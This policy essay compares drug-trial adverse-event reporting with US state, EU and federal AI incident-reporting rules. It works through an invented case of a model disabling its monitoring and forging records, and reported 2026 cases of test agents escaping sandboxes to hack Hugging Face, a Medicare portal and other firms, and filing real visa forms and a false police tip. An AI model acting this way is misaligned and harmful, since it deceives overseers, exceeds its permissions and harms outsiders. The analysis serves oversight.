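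The MHRA could still use what it knew about the case to protect other people. While it investigated, it refused to authorise first trials of similar drugs without further expert advice on whether the same thing could happen again. A regulator that hears about one disaster can take this precaution across the whole industry, including at companies that have never heard of the drug that caused it.

### Rennes, 2016

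BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that resembles the active ingredients of cannabis. The Portuguese company BIAL hoped to use it to treat conditions ranging from anxiety to chronic pain, and hired a French company, Biotrial, to test it on healthy volunteers. By the end of 2015, 84 people had taken the drug, and ANSM had not heard of any serious adverse events.

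On 6 January 2016, Biotrial began giving a new group of eight volunteers 50 milligrams a day, two and a half times the previous group's dose. Six received the drug and two a placebo. On 10 January, one of the men developed blurred vision and a severe headache, and that evening he went into hospital. By the next morning he was much worse, but nobody at Biotrial called the hospital to ask about him before giving the other seven volunteers their sixth dose at about eight o'clock. BIAL and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon. The man died on 17 January. Four others developed serious neurological problems, and the sixth man who had received the drug went into hospital only as a precaution.

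ANSM first heard about the case on Thursday 14 January. Its expert committee later concluded that the drug was most likely responsible, either directly or through a substance the body made from it, according to ANSM's *“FAAH inhibitors” CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016).

d'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings. Biotrial carried on with the doses without finding out how the man in hospital was doing, even though it had recognised that the drug might have caused his illness. It did not tell the other volunteers about him or ask them again for their consent, as French law required. And the companies informed ANSM too late. Biotrial disputed the inquiry's findings, according to CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine’s statement, disagrees with IGAS*. The government did not consider the failings serious enough to suspend the company's licence to run trials.

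ANSM heard after four days, within the usual seven-day deadline for a life-threatening reaction, but the delay still attracted a lot of attention. The inquiry relied on a separate French rule that required companies to tell the authority without delay about new safety facts, including the suspension of a trial. It admitted that the rule was vague. It was also unclear whether BIAL or Biotrial was supposed to report. Even today's EU rules allow up to seven days for notice of an urgent safety measure, although the sponsor must not delay unduly.

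A faster report to ANSM probably would not have prevented the sixth dose. Biotrial would have had to send it on Sunday night, and the agency would have had to read it and order a halt before eight the next morning. After Monday afternoon there were no more doses to stop. But ANSM could have insisted on closer neurological checks for the other volunteers, which the inquiry criticised Biotrial for failing to arrange.

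The other volunteers most needed the news on Monday morning. If Biotrial had told them that one of their group was in hospital and that the drug might be the reason, some would surely have refused another dose. No one can say how much this would have helped. Bird and colleagues note that a second volunteer already had symptoms on Sunday, so five doses may have been enough to cause serious harm.

A better rule for stopping the trial would have helped more than a faster report. The trial plan had guidelines on when not to raise the dose, but none on when to stop giving the drug to a group taking it. One of these guidelines applied only if at least four people in a group had the same severe reaction to the drug. The others, which covered problems such as abnormal blood tests, applied only if at least six people were affected, although only six people in each group received the drug. The plan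 also set no limit for serious events, such as a stay in hospital. It could have said that if one volunteer went into hospital, the others would stop taking the drug until a doctor had found out why. Biotrial's staff could have followed that rule on Sunday night without asking anybody.

### What ANSM did not know about the doses

ANSM could have intervened earlier if it had known more about the trial's progress. It had authorised the repeated doses without knowing how large they would be. BIAL and Biotrial were to choose each dose together as results came in. The approved plan did not mention a 50-milligram dose, and the companies chose it without having the blood measurements from the group that had taken 20 milligrams.

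Those measurements mattered because the body eliminated the drug slowly, and more slowly at higher doses. If the body eliminates half of the drug each day, a person who takes 50 milligrams daily will have about 97 milligrams in the body just after the fifth dose, close to the 100 milligrams that earlier volunteers had taken as a single dose. If eliminating half takes two days, the total will be about 140 milligrams, more than anyone had taken before. Bird and colleagues argue that the dose was hard to justify unless the companies knew that the drug left the body fairly quickly. There was also little reason to go so high, since 5 milligrams already blocked the target enzyme completely.

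There had also been a possible warning in the 10-milligram group, where two volunteers each had disturbed vision twice. The companies' safety committee decided that the drug was not the cause and allowed the next group to start. *Le Figaro* reported that a later brain scan showed one of the two had had a stroke, possibly around the time he took the drug. Disturbed vision that passes and needs no hospital care is not normally serious, so the companies would not have had to report it urgently. An independent committee might have asked for a brain scan before anyone took a higher dose.

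Under a duty to report only serious reactions, ANSM would therefore have learned nothing until the first man was in hospital. If the companies had also had to tell it each new dose in advance, and send the blood results and side effects so far, its reviewers could have objected to the 50-milligram dose before anyone took it. They might still have missed the problem, as they did not comment on the plan for raising doses when they authorised the trial. But they would have had a specific dose and human data to judge, and could have asked for the missing measurements while the trial continued at lower doses.

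### Secrecy and blame

US sponsors can tell FDA about problems more easily because the filing is confidential and, by rule, a safety report is not an admission.

FDA does not even reveal that an IND exists unless that fact is already public. A company can therefore describe its unfinished research to FDA without showing it to competitors. The protection is incomplete, since the company must also send its safety reports to the doctors running the trials. But without this protection, companies would have much more reason to tell FDA as little as possible.

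Secrecy can also keep useful warnings from other researchers. The Duff group's recommendations after the London trial covered information about unpublished trials and their adverse reactions, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform*. Bird and colleagues complained that BIAL had still not published its investigator's brochure 11 months after the death in Rennes. The French expert committee had seen the brochure but did not publish the blood measurements that outside scientists needed to check the choice of dose.

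A regulator can reduce the drawbacks of confidentiality by comparing files from different companies. After the Rennes trial, FDA reviewed the safety information on related drugs in US trials and found that they did not share BIA 10-2474's unusual toxicity, according to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose*. Competing companies could not have made this comparison without sharing their files. Once people have died in a trial, though, the case for publishing its results is much stronger than the company's interest in keeping them secret.

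The rule on admissions reduces the fear of blame by letting a sponsor tell FDA about a death before settling what caused it. Under the eCFR text, the rule covers safety reports and other safety information the sponsor submits, and it still applies if FDA releases them. It does not prevent an injured patient from suing the sponsor, so it cannot remove the fear of liability altogether.

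## What AI rules require to be reported before release

A drug sponsor has to report certain harms once the first volunteer takes the drug. AI developers have no similar general duty during training and testing. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm.

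Some older, general laws also apply to AI companies. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data about them leaks. These rules protect investors and people whose data has leaked, so they rarely apply when an unreleased model misbehaves inside the company that built it.

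Suppose only a developer's own staff can use its newest model. On Monday 1 February 2027, an engineer asks the model to repair faulty software. A monitoring program keeps interrupting the work, so the model switches the program off and forges its records to make it look as if it is still running. Nobody is harmed, and the model touches nothing outside the company. On 8 February, a colleague reads the logs closely and realises what happened. The company's safety team finishes its review on 22 February.

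A regulator would surely want to hear about this. Whether anyone has to tell it depends on a few words in each law.

### Death, injury or deception in California

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
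- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

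Only deception can make an incident reportable before anyone has been harmed. The forged records in the invented case are clearly deceptive, but the developer must also decide whether they show that a disaster on this scale has become materially more likely. The act contains no method for judging this. It is already hard for a drug sponsor to judge whether a drug may have injured one patient, and the developer has to estimate how much one episode changes the odds of something that has never happened. The developer also has an obvious interest in concluding that the change is small.

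If a model hacks another company during a test, the incident may well fall outside all four categories, provided that the model injures nobody, does less than $1 billion of damage and does not deceive its developer. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) reviewed the year's breakouts at the end of November and concluded that none had clearly met the definition.

The developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that loses control of a model that is about to hurt someone may therefore have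 no duty under this rule until the harm occurs, unless the model also deceived the developer.

The act does not define discovery. In the invented case, the company's report is due on 23 February if it discovered the incident when the colleague understood the logs, but on 9 March if it discovered the incident only when the safety team finished its review. American drug sponsors have similar room to delay, because their 15 days start when they decide that a finding qualifies for reporting.

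A report under SB 53 can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, whereas a drug sponsor must send FDA relevant new information. A drug sponsor must also list earlier incidents of the same kind, which SB 53 does not require of developers.

The duty applies only to frontier models, which the act defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power does not have to report on it, though the act encourages a report. This is a serious weakness because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The legislature seems to have expected the problem. According to AGORA's *California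 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, starting by 1 January 2027.

### Behaviour seen in evaluations

SB 53 covers testing, except that deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Suppose testers build a mock office network, leave an administrator's password where the model will find it, and wait to see whether it switches off the monitoring. If it does, the developer has no incident to report, because the testers designed the evaluation to bring out that behaviour. But if the testers only wanted to know whether the model could find security flaws, and it unexpectedly switched off the monitoring, the exception does not apply on its plain wording. The developer would then have to report the deception if it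 showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Much therefore depends on how a company describes the purpose of its tests. A broad description, such as "testing how the model behaves under pressure", could cover almost anything that happens. Drug regulators faced the same problem with expected reactions and dealt with it by comparing each case with a list the sponsor had written beforehand, but SB 53 has no such list.

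California excludes all deliberate tests for deception from its reporting rule, however alarming the result. Some exception is reasonable, because evaluators routinely provoke bad behaviour, often in thousands of runs, and a report every time they succeed would overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services, as reports overwhelmed FDA's cancer office. Drug law, however, does not exempt a finding because researchers went looking for it. Sponsors must report worrying results even from animal tests designed to find out what a drug damages.

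A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploying" means making the model available to people outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This duty does not apply to a model that only the company's own staff use.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

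SB 53 relies on periodic reports for models in internal use. If a developer above the same revenue threshold assesses whether using its models in-house could lead to a catastrophe, it must send a summary of the results to the state's emergency office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

SB 53's quarterly summary is the closest equivalent in American AI law to a drug sponsor's annual safety report, but its contents are much less clearly defined. The EU prescribes what the drug report must contain, whereas SB 53 asks for a summary of whatever assessments the developer has made and sets no minimum for what they must examine. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter might have nothing to summarise. It could not skip assessments indefinitely without risking a violation, because the act also requires each large developer to publish and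 follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

The forged records might appear in such a summary even if they were not a critical safety incident. But the company could reasonably leave them out if it thought they had little bearing on the risk of catastrophe, and the state would have no raw data to check the summary against.

California keeps both the incident reports and the summaries out of public records, and only staff with a specific need may see the reports on internal use. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Like FDA's silence about unapproved drugs, this confidentiality gives companies less reason to fear that reporting candidly will help a competitor.

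In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should put the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving government the means to check their claims. They think California needs to do more to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's wording supports their view, since a government that relies on companies' accounts needs some way to learn about events those accounts leave out.

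Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish staff who handle safety risks for telling the state's Attorney General about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. An AI employee usually has no personal duty to report anything to the state and may have to risk their career to do so, whereas the investigator in a drug trial usually works outside the company and must report each serious event.

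### Seventy-two hours in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's computing threshold and its definition of a critical safety incident, but gave developers much less time to report incidents. Developers' duties in both states begin on 1 January 2027.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four categories, including the exception for evaluations. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form "a reasonable belief" that it has. The more natural reading is that whichever comes first starts the 72 hours, since otherwise the second test would have no effect, but a developer might argue that "or" lets it wait for its own determination.

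Illinois law avoids this argument. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's bill, SB 315, on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72 hours only when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief. If the forged records qualify and the colleague understood them on 8 February, the report is due in Illinois on 11 February, even though the safety team is still reviewing them. This is a better rule than the one for American drug sponsors because a slow review does not give the company more time to report.

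The AI developer's 72-hour deadline is less than half the time a drug sponsor has to report a death. But the sponsor must report even one unexpected death that its drug may have caused, while the AI rule defines reportable incidents so narrowly that none may occur while the law is in force. A shorter deadline does not require developers to report incidents outside that definition.

Both states keep the 24-hour limit for reporting imminent danger to life, and both require summaries of risk from internal use. California lets developers set their own schedule for the summaries, but in New York, any schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office also receives New York's reports. In Illinois, reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

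The New York office can also write further rules, which could require more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They could fill some of the law's gaps without another vote in the legislature. Large developers must register with the office by 1 January, and registration was already open when EconoTimes published *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) in November.

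Illinois will have a similar requirement from 2027, when no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must be filed in advance, as an IND must, but it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, with no test results or plan for the next stage of testing. It would therefore not help an official judge whether an incident was surprising.

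From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably needed to check the company's compliance with the act's requirements on safety frameworks, published reports and internal-use summaries. FDA inspects trial records itself, but a private auditor with this access could also catch a company that leaves unfavorable findings out of its summaries. The audit does not expressly cover the duty to report incidents, though the auditor must examine how the company responds to incidents as part of its safety framework.

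A large developer that fails to report an incident in either state risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation. In California, the fine is up to $1 million. The offices that receive the reports in these three states have no power like FDA's clinical hold to stop a test or take a model out of internal use.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its incident rule, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

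Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

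Unlike the American laws, the Act counts harm to property without requiring 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage. But it has no category for deception that has not yet hurt anyone, so the company in the invented case would probably have nothing to report.

The Act gives no number of days. For that, companies look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The code sets these limits for a first report:

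| What the model led to | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The days run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer only has to suspect that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, which resembles the test for suspected drug reactions. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

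A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack. This is probably because a cyberattack can spread within hours, so an early warning lets other organisations protect themselves, whereas finding out whether a chatbot conversation contributed to a death may take days. In drug trials, the patient's doctor is usually there to judge whether the drug contributed.

The code's cybersecurity category goes further than the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta explain that the Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it is unclear whether the law required it to.

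### Whether the AI Act applies to research and testing

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company puts them on the market. In October 2026, the technology site The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this meant the law did not cover the breakouts during testing. If they are right, a company's duty to report in Europe would begin roughly where a drug sponsor's trial duties end.

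The lawyers can point to the Act's plain wording, which exempts testing and makes no exception for powerful models. Article 55 also places its duties on the "provider", which the Act defines as someone who puts a model on the market. A company that never releases a model in the EU arguably isn't a provider of that model.

Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that obligations can arise before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training has finished. These provisions would have much less effect if obligations began only at release. The Commission's guidelines adopt the same view, treating a model's life as beginning with its first large training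 run and later versions built on that run as the same model.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", meaning tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This could matter when a model breaks out of a simulated network and reaches real computers. A developer would argue that it never meant to test anything in the real world, and the wording favors the developer because the definition depends on the purpose of the test. The Commission could reply that the rule exists to protect outsiders, who face the same risk whether or not the developer intended the model to reach real computers.

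The Commission's position in the wider dispute seems much stronger for a model that is already on sale, or a new version of one, than for a model that the developer uses only internally and never intends to sell. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, states that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital cannot override the articles. Delaney and colleagues expect some developers to hold back their best models, so models used only internally could become the largest gap in the European rules.

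The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This appears to have been a preliminary inquiry, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission still planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale, which would hurt the developer badly but not stop it from using the model in-house.

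### The voluntary federal practices

The broadest definition of a reportable event is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, non-binding guidance that three US government bodies published in October 2026. They were NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, which defends the country's computer networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's current term for AI. Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations.

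The practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent here is a model with tools that let it act on its own. The limits may be explicit, such as a ban on using the internet, or implicit in the task. An incident counts whether it happens during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies' examples include making unauthorised payments and moving physical machinery.

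An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, that is not a control incident, though it may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies wanted to separate what agents do by themselves from what people make them do.

The forged records are a control incident on any reasonable reading, because the engineer asked only for a repair and the model disabled its monitoring without being told to. Classifying them this way does not require estimating the probability of catastrophe.

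The federal definition also differs from the state laws in how it treats evaluations. The laws in California, New York and Illinois depend on what the testers designed the evaluation to bring out, whereas the federal definition depends on what they told the agent to do. In the test with the planted password, the testers hoped to provoke the model but did not instruct it to switch anything off. The state laws would exclude the result, but it could be a control incident under the federal definition if the action was significant and broke a limit the testers had set.

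A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If the model had tried to switch off the monitoring and a second safeguard had stopped it, the attempt would probably count. Drug law has no close equivalent for patients. If a nurse notices the wrong dose before giving it, there is no adverse reaction to report. In AI, near misses can reveal a weak control before a model gets past it, but there could be an enormous number of them. The practices advise companies to score the severity of incidents and near misses, but leave the development of a common scale to future work.

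The ten practices run from preparation to reporting. Three concern disclosure: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. Others deal with detection, because no deadline starts under any of these laws if an incident is missed. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people could not read all the data. The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

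Federal officials have not finished this work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarised the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its subjects for future work include sharing incident information and dividing responsibility between developers and the companies that use their models.

The practices could still gain some legal force through the states. California can designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rule if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow that document would then break state law if it failed to meet those standards. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. Voluntary advice probably would not qualify as it stands.

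The White House has also put pressure on companies directly. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed in the accord to four layers of controls and audits. A White House task force has demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. A binding US drug regulation likewise requires doctors to report to the sponsor "immediately", but Congress has passed no law that would let the task force punish a developer for waiting.

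### The AI and drug rules compared

The binding American AI laws set reporting deadlines at least as short as those for drugs, but they apply to far fewer events. The federal practices cover the right events but don't require anyone to report them.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Time limit and when it starts | Who receives it | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug rules | A serious, unexpected suspected reaction, or a finding of significant risk | 7 days from first receipt if fatal or life-threatening; otherwise 15 days from deciding that it qualifies | FDA and the investigators | Covers all trials under an IND, and relevant animal and laboratory findings |
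| EU drug rules | A SUSAR | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15, from first awareness | EudraVigilance | Covers all authorised trials |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for imminent danger | Covers testing and internal use, except deception in tests designed to elicit it |
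| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority for imminent danger | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; police or another authority for imminent danger | The same |
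| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days from awareness under the voluntary code | AI Office | Disputed |
| US federal practices | A control incident | None in law | Government, affected parties and the public | Covers development, evaluation and use, but voluntary |

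## The AI testing incidents of 2026 judged by drug-trial rules

During 2026, AI models that companies were training or testing broke into a technology firm, entered a government health portal and sent a false tip to the police. Drug law does not cover these incidents, but it requires a drug sponsor to ask whether a harm was serious, whether it was unexpected and whether the drug may have caused it. Asking the same questions about the AI incidents can show which of them a similar rule for AI would have caught, and how soon.

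### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models worked as agents in an environment that the company meant to keep off the internet, with weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July, while looking for the answers to their test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

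Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

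Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. In a later update to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

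OpenAI had seen warning signs for almost two months:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service and put it out of action, another alert led OpenAI to take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. Testing resumed two days later.

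OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The managers who handled the alert of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model was still in training, was for internal use only, and lacked the safeguards of public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

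OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the breach on 10 September. Fischer and Presta write that the company had known for a month by then, which would put the discovery at around 10 August, and that it sent the news to a general public inbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

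OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging the unauthorised access and its poor handling of the response. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

### Visa applications and a murder tip

One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) dates one of them to May and the other 19 to August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.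 The department had not processed any of the applications, and said the model had not compromised its systems.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the tip form with a report of seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

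The police never acted on the tip because it went to spam. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic described both cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the organisations involved. It also briefed the White House.

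### Gemini's three intrusions

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The outside laboratory was much like an investigator in a drug trial, because it ran the test and could see the results first. Drug law would have required it to tell Google about the incident immediately, and Google would then have had to decide whether to report it to the regulator. The American state laws on AI put the duty to report on the developer alone, so they depend on the developer's contract with the laboratory to ensure that the developer learns of an incident.

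### No injuries, but findings that a drug sponsor would have to report

None of the five incidents counts as serious under drug law, because nobody is known to have died, gone to hospital or suffered lasting harm to their health as a result. FDA judges an event by what happened, so it doesn't matter that some of the incidents could have ended worse. For example, if detectives had read the false tip, they might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

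California's law, which was written for the most dangerous AI models, led to a similar result. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents broke into another company. State officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research institute on AI governance.

American drug sponsors must also report laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if nobody has been hurt. Several of the incidents look much more like these findings than like a patient's illness. The Hugging Face breach, for example, showed that a model could break into a well-defended company and tended to do so when a test was too hard.

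In drug trials, a finding is ordinarily significant enough to report to FDA if it would lead the sponsor to change how it runs the trial. The Hugging Face breach easily meets that standard, because OpenAI responded by locking away the research model's weights, delaying other training runs and removing the security test from use. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model.

The Medicare and Gemini intrusions probably qualify too. In each, a model entered computer systems without permission, and any sensible developer would tighten its tests after learning of it.

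OpenAI could object that it had removed safeguards on purpose, to test the limits of what its models could do. Drug law makes an allowance for this kind of test, since organ damage in animals must be reported only if it occurs at or near the dose that people will receive. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so the breach may reveal little about the risk to ordinary customers.

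This would be a good objection if the agents had attacked only a mock company inside the test. But they reached the real Hugging Face with the safeguards off, so Hugging Face actually received the dangerous dose. The same applies to Medicare. When a model can affect outsiders during a test, the relevant level of exposure is the one in the test.

The two Anthropic cases are harder to judge. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed earlier in the year, and says they had "minimal real-world impact". Both involved forms that anyone could fill in. But the obvious response to the police tip is to tell the model not to submit forms, which would change how the company runs its tests. Read literally, FDA's standard would make the tip reportable for that reason alone.

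The standard works for drugs because changing a trial plan takes effort and usually needs an ethics board's agreement, so sponsors do it only for good reasons. An AI developer can add a line to a model's instructions in a minute, and may do so many times a day. The standard would probably cover thousands of trivial faults if it were applied to AI without adjustment.

The visa applications deserve a report more than the police tip does, because the model made the same mistake 20 times, using the real system when it could not use the practice one. That did little damage at a visa office, but the same mistake could do a great deal if the practice system stood in for a bank or a power station. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance of October.

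To judge how prone the model is to this mistake, a regulator would also need to know how many chances it had to make it. Twenty real applications would be much more alarming in 100 attempts than in ten million. The rise from one in May to 19 in August could mean that the model had become more likely to make the mistake, or only that Anthropic ran the task more often. The 12 heart attacks in the arthritis trial raised the same problem.

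### Whether anyone expected this behaviour

A drug reaction is unexpected if it is not on the list the sponsor wrote beforehand. AI developers have no such list. The closest equivalent is the system card, a document on a model's abilities and behaviour that the developer publishes at release.

OpenAI might say it expected something like the Hugging Face breach. Its agents were trying to cheat on a test, which AI researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI points out that AI systems have done this for at least a decade. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' wishes.

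But under drug law, a reaction also counts as unexpected if it is more specific or more severe than the one listed. OpenAI says most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. A list that mentioned these would not cover a break-in at another company, just as an entry for hepatitis does not cover the death of liver tissue. The breach was therefore unexpected in the legal sense, even if some researchers had predicted it.

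A drug sponsor cannot call a reaction expected just because other drugs of the same class have caused it, so by the same rule Google could not call Gemini's intrusions expected on the grounds that other companies' models had done similar things.

When OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in August, it already knew from the Hugging Face breach that its models could break into outside systems. Under the EU drug rules, this would not matter, because the sponsor has to use the version of the list of expected reactions in force when the reaction happened. The Medicare access happened on 18 June, before the Hugging Face breach.

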